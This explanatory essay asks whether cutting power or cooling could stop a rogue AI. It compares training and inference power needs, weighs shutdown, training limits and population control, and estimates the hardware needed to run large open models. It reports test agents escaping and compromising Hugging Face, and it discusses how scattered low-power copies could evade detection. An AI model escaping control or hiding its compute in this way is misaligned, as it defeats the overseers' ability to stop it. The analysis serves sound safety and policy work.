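# Can cutting power stop a rogue AI? The gap between running a model and training one

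## Training a model, running a model, and the electricity each uses

Infrastructure denial is the attempt to stop or limit an AI system by cutting off electricity, cooling or network connections to the computers it runs on. The usual target is a rogue AI, meaning a system that acts outside any human's control. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) think governments may need the ability to shut down a data center on short notice if a rogue AI is running there. They also suggest research into switching off parts of the electrical grid in case a rogue AI spreads to personal computers, though they are unsure that anything would work at that point. How well such measures work depends partly on how much electricity the AI needs, which varies enormously with what it is doing.

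In July 2026, some AI systems escaped their controls to a limited extent. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents broke out of the test environment, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defenses, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, and until then nobody at Hugging Face would have known whose electricity to cut.

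### Training and inference

The systems behind ChatGPT and Claude are large language models. Each consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are words or parts of words.

Training is the computation that produces the weights. The model predicts the next token in a passage of existing text, and the training program measures how wrong the prediction was and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across a significant share of all the text on the internet. The work is counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as a multiplication. According to Ostrovsky (2026), *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for the research group Epoch AI, training a recent frontier model (one of the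 most capable of its time) takes around 10^26 FLOPs.

Training a large model on a single chip would take too long to be useful. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* (2025) calculates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need several hundred thousand years to train Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, even if the model fit in the tablet's memory. Developers therefore divide the training text among many accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation. Each group of chips processes its share, then all the groups combine their corrections over a fast network before taking the next step. Grok 4's training used about 100,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100, a data-center accelerator made by Nvidia.

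Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists the sizes of several dozen models whose weights anyone can download. One of the largest, a version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights, takes up 378 gibibytes (about 406 gigabytes), or roughly one byte per weight, and fits on an ordinary portable drive. Copying the files doesn't require repeating the training, and the copy is exactly as capable as the original.

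Inference is running the finished model to produce output. The weights now stay fixed, and each new token takes one pass through them. Ostrovsky estimates that a typical chatbot response takes something like 100 trillion calculations, so a frontier training run involves about as much arithmetic as a trillion responses. For someone who wants to run a model, memory is usually a harder requirement to meet than calculation, because the weights have to fit in the accelerators' own memory with some room left for the text in progress.

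One server, or node, can often provide that, typically with eight accelerators. NVIDIA lists 640 gigabytes of accelerator memory for its DGX H100, which has eight H100s, and the 406-gigabyte Qwen model runs on a node with the same eight chips. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a Japanese university hospital's single server, which has eight newer H200 accelerators with 1,128 gigabytes of memory between them. The hospital compared three downloadable models that would run on it: Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, both released in April 2026, and DeepSeek V3.2, from December 2025. A larger model may need several nodes, but that is still far fewer chips than the hundred thousand that training occupies for months.

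Fine-tuning falls between running a model and training one from scratch. It trains an existing model further, using far less computation than training from scratch. A rogue AI might use fine-tuning to try to improve itself in small steps, or it might train, or help to train, a new and more capable successor.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, measured in watts, kilowatts (a thousand watts) or megawatts (a thousand kilowatts). Energy is the total electricity used over a period. A machine that draws one kilowatt for one hour uses one kilowatt-hour.

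A kettle shows the difference between power and energy. It draws about 2 kilowatts but heats for perhaps three minutes, so it uses only a tenth of a kilowatt-hour. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Energy use in homes* puts the average American household at about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, or an average of 1.2 kilowatts over the year's 8,760 hours. So the kettle briefly draws more power than the whole house does on average, but uses a tiny part of the house's energy.

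For anyone planning to cut a supply, power is usually the first number to look at, because it measures how large a supply an activity needs to continue at its present rate. Energy is used to work out how long a battery or a tank of fuel would last, and how long a large job would take on a small supply. A training run that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days (round numbers, for illustration) uses 240 million kilowatt-hours, a year's electricity for about 23,000 American homes. A 10-kilowatt supply would take about 2,700 years to deliver the same energy.

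The table puts one node and one frontier site among more familiar loads.

| Load | Power |
| --- | --- |
| Light bulb | 10 watts |
| American house, averaged over the year | 1.2 kilowatts |
| Kettle, while heating | 2 kilowatts |
| One node of eight H100s, at most | 10 kilowatts |
| Town of 10,000 American houses, homes only, on average | 12 megawatts |
| City of San Diego, on average | 800 megawatts |
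| Largest AI data center, November 2026 | 1,000 megawatts |

The last two figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The top site is Anthropic and Amazon's at New Carlisle. Epoch AI estimates how much power the site's computers can draw, not how much they draw on a given day, and a site that size need not be devoted to a single training run. Even so, its capacity is about a hundred thousand times the power of the node.

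Figures for AI electricity can differ by a factor of two or more simply because they count different equipment. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the eight in a node account for 5.6 kilowatts. NVIDIA's stated maximum for the whole node is 10.2 kilowatts, because the ordinary processors, memory, networking and fans need electricity too. Then there is the building. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how the load grows from chip to facility at peak operation, mainly from the specifications of a newer Nvidia system:

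- the servers draw 1.53 times what their accelerators draw
- network switches and other computing equipment outside the servers bring in a factor of 1.14
- cooling, lighting and electrical losses bring in another 1.4

Multiplied together, these factors give 2.44, so the accelerators use only about 40% of the electricity a facility takes in. The 1,000 megawatts at New Carlisle covers the computing equipment but not the cooling. If Amazon's facilities need 1.2 times the power of their computing equipment, as Epoch AI assumes, the whole site would need about 1,200 megawatts.

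### Cutting the electricity

An accelerator without electricity stops computing at once and loses whatever was in its working memory. The server also keeps the weights on disk, which holds data without power. NVIDIA's node has about 30 terabytes of such storage for data, enough for some 75 copies of the Qwen file. When the supply returns, the machine can load the weights and carry on, so the cut stops inference on that machine for as long as the power stays off.

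Data centers also have backup power. Batteries or flywheels carry the load for the first moments of an outage, then generators, usually diesel, take over. Plans for one of the data centers in Project Rainier, the Anthropic and Amazon program, include 238 emergency diesel generators. Shutting down such a site therefore requires cutting off its backup power as well as its grid connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalog of ways to check that countries keep to limits on AI, describes emergency shutdown as unplugging a data center from both its primary and backup supplies. It also describes the narrower option of unplugging particular chips or servers while the rest of the building stays on.

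### Stopping the cooling

The other method works through heat. Accelerators turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat (Lu, Ge and colleagues, *ETCInfer*, 2026), so a 10-kilowatt node gives off as much heat as six or seven portable electric heaters. In a modern AI data center, liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers then release the heat outdoors.

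If cooling stops while the electricity stays on, the chips get hotter, which triggers two stages of protection. First, a chip throttles, lowering its clock speed so that it does less work and produces less heat. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the hardware's own thermal slowdown reduces clock speed by a factor of two or more. If the temperature keeps rising, the chip shuts down. The thresholds depend on the chip model. A reply to Rei in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Nvidia-smi GPU target temperature / Maximum Operating Temperature* gives an example with slowdown at 92°C and shutdown at 95°C.

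How long this takes depends on where the heat gets stuck. If nothing carries heat away from the hardware at all, the temperature rises at a rate equal to the power divided by the hardware's capacity to absorb heat, which is its mass times its specific heat. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) does the sum for a 5-kilowatt module weighing 25 kilograms, with a specific heat of 500 joules per kilogram per degree:

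5,000 / (25 × 500) = 0.4 degrees per second

The module heats through its 25-degree safety margin in about a minute. It is meant for space, where there is no surrounding air to absorb heat. In a building where the chillers fail but the server fans keep running, the heat first has to warm the room.

An accident in the Netherlands shows the slower version and how closely the two levers are connected. According to Google Cloud's *Incident Report* (2026), the utility's voltage dipped for three thousandths of a second on July 15, 2026, and breakers disconnected both of a data center's grid feeds. Backup power took over on one feed and failed on the other. Of the three rows of servers on the failed feed, two switched to the working one and the third lost power. The dip had also knocked out the controller for the chillers. The chillers still had electricity, but the pumps that move the chilled water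 had stopped, so the chillers shut down as well. After about an hour, some storage machines switched themselves off because of the heat. After two hours, the hall reached 44°C, which is above the machines' safe limit. An hour and a half later, Google's engineers had shut down everything they could still reach. All of it was running again the next day.

These were general cloud servers. According to Epoch AI, a rack (a cabinet of servers) outside AI commonly uses about 10 kilowatts, while a current AI rack uses more than 100, so a hall full of accelerators would probably have overheated sooner. Other data centers have the same weak point in their cooling. *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026) models a typical layout in which backup equipment keeps the servers powered through a disturbance, but the motors of the chillers and cooling-tower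 fans connect directly to the grid and trip when the voltage sags.

A computing site gives off as much heat as the electricity it draws, so its cooling needs grow with its power use. A site drawing hundreds of megawatts has to remove hundreds of megawatts of heat, using rows of outdoor equipment large enough to identify in satellite images. A ten-kilowatt installation gives off about as much heat as the central air conditioner of a large house removes. Disabling the cooling is therefore a second way to stop a large installation, but it adds much less against a small one, which uses too little electricity and gives off too little heat to be singled out easily.

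Both levers also act on only one place at a time. When racks overheated in one of Amazon's Virginia data centers in May 2026, customers lost servers and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halted trading. The Stack reported that Amazon moved traffic away from the affected zone as part of the recovery. A rogue AI with copies of its weights in several places might be able to do something similar. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that switching off works well for a model on known infrastructure, but says the difficulty comes when the model's activity extends beyond that machine.

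"Stopping" a rogue AI could thus mean halting a copy that is already running, reducing how many copies run at once, preventing fine-tuning, or preventing the training of a successor. Barnett and colleagues similarly treat limits on training, on inference and on the adjustment of finished models as separate capacities that a government might need. These activities use very different amounts of electricity and can happen in different places, so a power cut could end some of them, only reduce others, and leave others running elsewhere.

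## Three views of what cutting the power can achieve

Researchers disagree about what cutting the power can realistically stop. Some think that cutting off infrastructure can shut down a rogue AI that is already running. Others think that a dangerous model is nearly uncontrollable once it exists, so governments should focus on keeping anyone from training one. Still others expect some copies to survive any crackdown, but doubt that a large population of them could last, because they would need more hardware than they could hide.

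Some people hold more than one of these views. Most of this writing is about accelerators, with cutting electricity as one of several ways to disable them. The arguments mostly apply to power cuts too, but the difference matters in a few places.

### Shutting down a system that is already running

Barnett and colleagues make the case for shutdown in an appendix on emergencies. They consider it fairly straightforward technically, as long as the AI runs only in data centers. A data center has an address, an owner, a grid connection and staff who know where the switches are. Shutdown also works the same way however capable the model is, and nobody has to understand the model's goals or find a flaw in its software.

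Governments could build much of this capacity with existing tools. Barnett and colleagues graded 35 possible measures by technological readiness, from high (no technical hurdle remains) to low (no working prototype exists). They gave a high grade to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers, and controls that act on a whole data center, such as kill switches for its chips. They gave a low grade to monitoring or restricting personal computers and gaming hardware.

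Cutting the power, though, requires knowing where the AI is running. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing its network address, and think watermarks in AI-written text, or software that recognizes such text, might help. In their optimistic scenario, the AI has reached only a few data centers, all easy to locate. In the pessimistic one, many copies run on consumer hardware or on a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and finding them could be effectively impossible. Even an easy case can take days. OpenAI needed four to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents.

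The number of sites matters too, because one surviving copy may be enough for the AI to start again. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to cut off a site has a 95% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance of stopping the AI everywhere is then 95% for one site, 60% for ten and less than 1% for a hundred. So Barnett and colleagues pair shutdown with measures to slow the AI's spread. Cloud providers, online financial services and freelance work platforms could check that their customers are human, security teams could look for weaknesses in advance, and publicity campaigns could discourage people from cooperating with a rogue AI.

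Finally, the operators have to comply. If a data center has backup generators, the people who run it are best placed to turn everything off, and they may not want to. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) is a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett expects that a highly capable model would create strong incentives to keep it running despite its risks, and that people would disagree about how large those risks were. A government can order a company on its own territory to comply, but it has less influence over a data center abroad and probably very little over a foreign military one.

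All of this is most likely to work in the first hours after an escape, while the AI is still mostly on its developer's machines. In case it fails, Barnett and colleagues also want fail-safes in stock markets, power grids and supply chains, to limit the damage an AI could do there.

### Preventing the training of a dangerous model

Barnett was also lead author on the paper with the appendix on emergency shutdown. In the 2026 paper he argues that a successful policy would most likely have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model.

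Barnett's argument starts from a broad definition. He calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm directly, if it could substantially help develop another model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. A model that couldn't hurt anyone itself but was very good at AI research would therefore qualify.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the most common type of accelerator. In nodes of eight H100s, these would draw up to about 13 or 130 megawatts respectively, not counting cooling. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centers, so a government that wants to monitor training knows roughly where to look.

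But the finished model needs only a few GPUs to run. To contain it, a government would have to monitor every small cluster that could run it, which Barnett considers substantially harder than restricting training. If someone has released the weights publicly or secretly copied them, he thinks stopping people from running the model could become effectively impossible.

One might hope to solve this by deleting the model. Barnett's answer is that nobody knows how to verify that every copy is gone, for several reasons:

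- The files are small. The weights of the top downloadable models total around 1 terabyte, which a one-gigabit internet connection could send in a little over two hours.
- Ordinary training already produces many copies. The developer runs numerous instances of the model on different hardware and saves checkpoints, or snapshots of the weights, along the way.
- Even a tamper-proof log of the training run wouldn't settle the matter, because someone might reconstruct the weights from physical traces that the chips give off as they work. The developer would find this much easier than an outsider would.
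- Surveillance that begins after training may begin too late, since a copy could already have left.

The last premise is that a model able to automate AI research could find better training methods through inference alone. Better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability, and with enough of them, someone could train a dangerous model on a cluster too small to attract attention. Leaving a few copies running could therefore gradually undermine the limits on training as well.

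If all these premises are right, the easiest place to intervene is the training run. Barnett describes a regime in which countries prohibit training above a certain amount of computation, gather large clusters into monitored data centers, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that would make the limit less effective. People could keep using existing models. He thinks that creating a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse, but that governments could recover from weak enforcement or a failure in chip monitoring.

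Cutting the power plays only a small part in this plan. If countries didn't trust the monitoring, they might switch off or disconnect their chips as a last resort and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. That would be expensive, because it would also end all the useful inference on those chips. Against a rogue AI that has escaped and can replicate itself, Barnett mentions electromagnetic pulses and a global internet shutdown, but thinks even those might fail.

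The argument about deletion is somewhat weaker for a rogue AI than for a rival state. Barnett asks whether one government could prove to another that it had destroyed a model, and a single hidden backup would defeat the proof. Someone trying to stop a rogue AI worries instead about whether the AI, or anyone willing to help it, has a copy and a machine to run it on. A backup on a disconnected disk in the developer's safe isn't an immediate danger. But a rogue AI may have reasons to make copies, and the people searching for them wouldn't have a list of where they were.

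The plan also assumes that nobody has yet trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett permits inference on existing models because he judges that they are below that level of danger, but he also says that nobody can measure exactly where the threshold lies. If a model has already crossed it, limits on training can still block a more capable successor, but they don't affect the copies in circulation.

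### Limiting the number of copies

The third view came up in an exchange on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) warned of AIs that could copy themselves to new computers, pay for those computers, and adapt to attempts to shut them down. He compared such an AI to an endemic virus, which can spread again if it survives in even one place. Eliminating the AI might therefore require more sacrifice than anyone would accept. But he expected the number of AIs to level off eventually.

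The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this wasn't a very compelling threat. Rogue AIs would have to live on the fringes of society and constantly fight off people's efforts to find them. If they grew large enough to spend large amounts of money, they would also have to fool the police and escape general scrutiny. Ngo thought that a group of AIs using millions of dollars' worth of computing would in effect be a large criminal organization, which the authorities would have many ways to detect and suppress. But he thought superintelligent AIs could manage all this.

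Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked on tests comparing AI agents with humans, took a position between the two. He thought that roughly human-level rogue AIs might be difficult to shut down completely, even with a concerted global effort, but agreed that limiting their scale was certainly possible. He thought the world could keep them from getting most of the GPU supply, and that their situation would get worse as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips more carefully. He explicitly didn't claim that rogue AIs could get 5% of all GPUs, or as many as a well-funded legitimate company has.

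Much of the exchange was about how hard it would be to keep rogue AIs from getting computers. Ngo suggested that it would be hard to stop them from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was less sure, because that would mean controlling who buys or rents machines with eight H100s, which he thought might be quite difficult. Another commenter said they had rented three such machines the week before without any identity check. This one case suggests that the controls Ngo had in mind were not yet in place everywhere.

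They also disagreed about the effect of a large AI workforce. Greenblatt thought rogue AIs might have vast amounts of fairly skilled labor, more than any human organization has had, and didn't know whether that would favor them or the people hunting them. Ngo answered that more labor would make them easier to detect and shut down. Wijk imagined the AIs working as dozens or hundreds of separate groups, each able to handle its own security, and noted that governments have found insurgencies and hacker networks very hard to eliminate fully. If Wijk is right, a larger population would not necessarily make each group easier to find. Ngo's point applies better to whatever the groups share, such as a source of money or a supplier of chips.

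The table estimates power use from NVIDIA's maximum power draw for an eight-H100 node, excluding cooling, and rental cost from Segerie's illustrative price of $1 per GPU per hour. Actual prices vary, so the last column shows only the rough scale of the cost.

| Nodes | Maximum power | American houses with the same average use | Rent per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 kilowatts | 9 | $70,000 |
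| 100 | 1 megawatt | 850 | $7 million |
| 1,000 | 10 megawatts | 8,500 | $70 million |
| 12,500 (100,000 GPUs) | 128 megawatts | 106,000 | $880 million |

At that price, a million dollars a year pays for only about 14 nodes. If Ngo is right that spending millions attracts attention, the financial limit might start to matter at a few dozen nodes. Electricity is a weaker limit because the nodes can be spread out. A thousand nodes in one building would need as much power as a small town, supplied through a utility connection that somebody can disconnect. If each node were in a different building, each site would need only about as much power as nine houses to run it.

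Defenders wouldn't need to find every machine to keep the numbers down. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rogue AI can increase its number of machines by 10% a month. If defenders find and cut off 5% of them each month, the population still grows by about 4.5% a month. If they find 15%, it shrinks by 6.5% a month and halves in about ten months. Even then, a population of 1,000 machines would take more than eight years to fall to one. This fits Wijk's position fairly well, since a moderate rate of detection can limit the number of machines, but eliminating them takes a much higher one. If larger populations are also easier to find, as Ngo expects, the numbers would tend to level off where losses match growth.

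All this assumes that people would look for the AIs. One participant put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs at only around 60%. The participant knew of no law against such AIs existing, and thought that dealing with them would require either cooperation among dozens of countries or cyberattacks abroad. If the AIs behaved like small businesses and caused no obvious harm, there might be no major effort to limit them.

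### Where the views part

People disagree partly because they picture different AIs. Shutdown seems plausible to people who imagine an AI in a single company's data center, but not to those who imagine a hundred scattered copies. The answer also depends on four questions of fact.

Estimates differ on how much hardware, and therefore power, a dangerous model would need to run. Barnett assumes a few GPUs. In the forum exchange, Greenblatt guessed that a large model might take up 5 terabytes even with its weights stored compactly, and so need 8 to 12 nodes. Wijk did a rough calculation for a model of about 10 terabytes split across 20 nodes, which would draw up to 204 kilowatts. For every token, each node would pass about 32 kilobytes of intermediate results to the next. A connection carrying one gigabyte a second could handle at most 30,000 tokens a second, and Wijk halved that to be realistic.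 At that lower rate, the chips would run at about 20–25% of capacity. He called the arrangement borderline but probably workable.

Even 204 kilowatts is only about a sixtieth of the 13 megawatts that the smaller of Barnett's two training clusters needs. But Barnett also notes that some models become more capable when they run for longer on a problem. If a model were dangerous only when it ran for a very long time on each problem, it might need a large cluster, and power cuts would be much more effective against it.

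Limiting the number of copies is a good outcome only if a small population is fairly harmless. Wijk thought that causing significant damage would probably require more advanced capabilities, many more resources, or an AI that people had already deployed in key areas such as the military. Barnett likewise allows that some self-replicating systems might spread widely without being capable of large-scale harm. Greenblatt was concerned about a less direct effect. He thought that a serious attempt to slow down AI development might be about 20% less likely to work if powerful AIs were in the wild, even if they did nothing dramatic.

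Wijk thought a single inference setup would be very hard to find because it wouldn't need much power. Barnett suggests checking for hidden facilities with satellite images, analysis of power infrastructure and records of chip sales. The first two methods probably work best on large sites, so finding small ones would depend more on the sales records. Barnett expects tracing chips to get harder as smuggling and ordinary sales spread them to more owners.

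The remaining question is whether a system confined to a few machines could improve itself. Ngo argued that rogue AIs would have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models to stay relevant, with far less computing power. Segerie replied that this wouldn't hold if the companies paused, because the rogue AIs could then catch up at their own pace. Ngo responded that a world able to pause AI development could also easily throttle rogue AIs. Greenblatt partly disagreed, because a company needs human employees, whom a government can track, while a rogue AI might not need any. Barnett's case for acting before training also depends heavily on whether a confined system could improve itself. If a few copies can make real progress in AI research through inference alone, then confining them to a few machines only delays the threat. If they can't, a government that controls the large power supplies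 could probably hold a rogue AI near the capability it had when it escaped.

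## How much power it takes to run an existing model

Barnett assumes that a dangerous model would need only a few GPUs to run. Greenblatt guessed 8 to 12 nodes, or 64 to 96 GPUs. The gap probably comes mostly from different assumptions about the model's size. A larger model needs more memory, so the smallest machine that can run it at a useful speed is larger and draws more power.

### What takes up the memory

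The memory a model needs has two parts:

memory = (number of weights × bytes per weight) + (number of conversations × working memory per conversation)

Developers have commonly stored each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. At that precision, a model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes. Storing the weights in 8 bits halves this, and 4 bits halves it again, to 16 gigabytes.

Storing a model's weights at lower precision means rounding them. Sixteen bits can represent about 65,000 values, while four bits can represent only 16. To limit the rounding error, 4-bit formats give each small block of weights its own scaling factor, so the 16 values only have to cover that block's range. Some developers also apply the rounding during the later stages of training, so that the weights adjust to compensate for it.

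The working memory exists because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Recalculating everything from the start of the conversation each time would be very slow, so the software keeps intermediate results for every token so far. These take up more memory as the conversation gets longer.

In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many conversations an accelerator can handle at once when answers are short and when they are long. They ran Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on a single B200, a newer Nvidia accelerator with 192 gigabytes of memory. The weights left about 128 gigabytes free. In ordinary chat, where answers averaged about 600 tokens, the accelerator could handle 512 conversations at once. On reasoning problems, where answers averaged about 7,000 tokens, it could handle only 128, which is roughly a gigabyte of free memory for each.

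All those conversations share one copy of the weights, so a rogue AI working as a hundred agents wouldn't need a hundred times the hardware of one agent. Counting agents would therefore be a poor way to estimate how much electricity it uses.

Many of the largest open models use a design called mixture-of-experts, which reduces the computation per token but not the memory needed. Most of the network consists of blocks called experts, and a small part of the model selects a few of them for each token. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. Chung and colleagues found that a Qwen mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, which uses 3 billion of them per token, needed 3.6 times less energy per token than the ordinary 32-billion-weight model. But a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion weights, which uses 22 billion per token, needed more energy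 than the 32-billion-weight model because its weights had to be spread over more accelerators.

### An example: Kimi K3.1 Pro

In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) calls it the world's largest open model by number of weights. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July.

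Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Each token passes through 16 of 896 experts and uses 104 billion weights, or about 4% of the model. At 16 bits each, the weights would take up 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot AI stores most of them in 4 bits, and storing all of them that way would take 1.4 terabytes.

The actual files are a little larger. Hyperstack, which rents out accelerators, measured them at 1,561 gigabytes. Runpod, another rental company, puts the average at about 4.5 bits per weight, because the scaling factors take up space and some parts of the model are stored at higher precision. K3.1 Pro's files are the same size, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026).

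*Kimi K3 from day zero*, a post by Umans, a company that serves the model, compares the size of the model's weights with the memory in a node. Eight B200 chips have 1,536 gigabytes in total, about 25 gigabytes too few to hold the weights, even with no conversations running. Eight B300s, the next version of the chip, have 2,304 gigabytes, which leaves about 740 for conversations and the software.

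The node counts in the table come from *Kimi K3*, a setup guide for SGLang, a program that runs large models. The power figures are NVIDIA's stated maximums for its own eight-accelerator systems: 10.2 kilowatts with H100s or H200s, 14.3 with B200s and about 14 with B300s. These figures exclude cooling and any networking between nodes.

| Accelerator | Memory per node | Nodes for Kimi K3 | Maximum power |
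| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 640 GB | 4 | 41 kilowatts |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | 2 | 20 kilowatts |
| B200 | 1,536 GB | 2 | 29 kilowatts |
| B300 | 2,304 GB | 1 | 14 kilowatts |

The same model can need 14 kilowatts on newer chips or 41 on older ones. A B300 node has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 node and uses about 1.4 times the power. If that trend continues, the power needed to run a given model will keep falling after its release.

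People have run the model on the hardware at both ends of the table. Spheron ran K3.1 Pro on one B300 node. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s in four nodes, although the official instructions did not list the H100 as supported. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started, with its full million-token context available. Restarting after a power cut would probably take about as long.

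Such long contexts are practical because 69 of K3's 93 layers keep a fixed-size summary in working memory instead of separate results for every token. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a post by the developers of vLLM, another program for running models, explains that one layer's summary takes about as much memory as an ordinary layer's results for a few thousand tokens. Beyond that length, the summary saves memory, and the saving grows as the conversation gets longer.

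Rounding the weights further can reduce the hardware needed. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* is a version of K3 that stores the experts at 2.5 bits per weight, which brings the whole model to around 900 gigabytes. It fits on one H200 node, with room for about 700,000 tokens of context. That halves the maximum power for H200s to about 10 kilowatts. Rounding this coarsely usually makes a model somewhat less accurate.

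A computer with much less memory could still run K3 by reading the weights from disk as it needed them, but much more slowly. Each token uses 104 billion weights, or about 58 gigabytes at 4.5 bits per weight. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) gives the combined memory speed of eight B200s as 64 terabytes per second, fast enough to read 58 gigabytes in about a thousandth of a second. A disk system that reads 10 gigabytes per second (an assumed figure) would take nearly six seconds per token, so a 1,000-token answer could take more than an hour and a half. Keeping the most-used weights in memory would help, but the machine would still be far too slow for most purposes.

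### Measured power

NVIDIA's maximum is meant for planning the power supply, and real machines draw less. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues measured the power draw of a node of eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York (*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, 2024).

They trained an image classifier twice and a language model once, and also ran a stress test designed to push every processor to its limit:

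- Idle, the node drew 1.9 kilowatts.
- Training the image classifier took a median of 4.7 or 6.3 kilowatts, depending on how many images the node processed at a time.
- Training the language model took a median of 7.9 kilowatts and peaked at 8.4.
- The stress test peaked at 8.5.

The highest reading was about 17% below the rated 10.2 kilowatts. Although these figures cover only one node with one set of components, 8 to 9 kilowatts seems a better estimate than 10 for a busy H100 node. If a B300 node had the same margin, it would peak at around 12 kilowatts, but this is only an extrapolation.

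Running a model often takes less power than training one. When a model generates text for only a few conversations, the accelerators spend much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, which leaves their arithmetic circuits partly idle. Chung and colleagues saw this when they ran DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, on eight B200s. Power draw rose as they added conversations, but even the largest number that fit in memory did not fully use the chips. A node running a single agent would therefore probably draw much less than its rated power, though more than when idle.

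Chung and colleagues mostly report energy per token, across 1,858 combinations of model, task and hardware. Handling many conversations together cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five, because the accelerators read the weights once and use them for all the conversations. With the same limit on response time, the newer B200s used less energy than H100s in 63 of 72 comparisons of language models, with a median saving of 35%.

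Lower precision had a less consistent effect. With 8 to 16 conversations at a time, the 8-bit versions of models used more energy than the 16-bit versions in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%, partly because converting between formats takes extra work. With 65 to 256 conversations, the 8-bit versions used less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons, by a median of 11%.

In a power cut, these savings matter less than how much memory the model needs, because the AI still has to have a machine that can hold its weights.

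### Eight desktop machines

Hardware other than data center accelerators can also have enough memory. *BIG AI Cluster Little Power the 8x NVIDIA GB10 Cluster*, from the computer hardware review site ServeTheHome, describes eight small desktop machines connected by a fast network. Each has 128 gigabytes of memory and a GB10, an Nvidia chip that combines a processor and a GPU.

The reviewers built the cluster to run Kimi K2.5, one of K3's predecessors. That model has about 1.1 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*. At 4 bits per weight it takes up roughly 550 gigabytes, which fits within the eight machines' combined 1,024 gigabytes. The reviewers also ran Kimi K2.6, one of the three models that the Japanese hospital tested on its eight-H200 server.

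NVIDIA sells its own version of the machine with a 240-watt power adapter. Eight of these machines could draw at most 1.9 kilowatts, not counting the network switch. That is about as much as a kettle uses, and less than a fifth of the maximum for the hospital's type of server.

The cluster's drawback is speed. Each desktop reads its memory at 273 gigabytes per second, compared with about 8,000 for a B200. Qwen3.5-397B, the 397-billion-weight model from the earlier example, uses 17 billion weights per token, or about 8.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Four desktops working in parallel could read those weights at most about 130 times a second, which limits one conversation to about 130 tokens per second unless the software produces several tokens per pass. The real speed is lower because the machines also have to exchange results over the network for every token.

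Because of this overhead, ServeTheHome recommended running the Qwen model on four machines rather than eight. The four machines' power adapters supply less than a kilowatt in total, whereas the node of eight H100s that otherwise ran the same model can draw up to 10.2 kilowatts.

Running many conversations at once increases total output. GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller model from OpenAI, fits on one desktop. ServeTheHome estimated that eight desktops, each running its own copy of the model with 32 conversations at once, would produce around 1,200 tokens per second in total. Each conversation would get under 5 tokens per second, about the pace of quick reading.

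### Is "a few kilowatts" right?

Barnett's "few GPUs" fits models of up to about a trillion weights well. The desktop cluster runs Kimi K2.5 on about 2 kilowatts. According to vLLM (2026), two B300s can hold the 4-bit weights of the DeepSeek models. That is a quarter of a B300 node, and a quarter of the node's maximum power is about 3.5 kilowatts.

K3.1 Pro already needs more, at 14 kilowatts on the newest chips in the table and about 40 on H100s. It would be fairer to say that the largest open models need 10 to 40 kilowatts.

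The leading closed models could be larger still. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how many weights their models have, so any single number is a guess. Outsiders can tell little about size from prices, which reflect profit margins as well as costs, or from speed, which mostly depends on how many weights a model uses per token. A mixture-of-experts model could have twice as many weights in total and run almost as fast.

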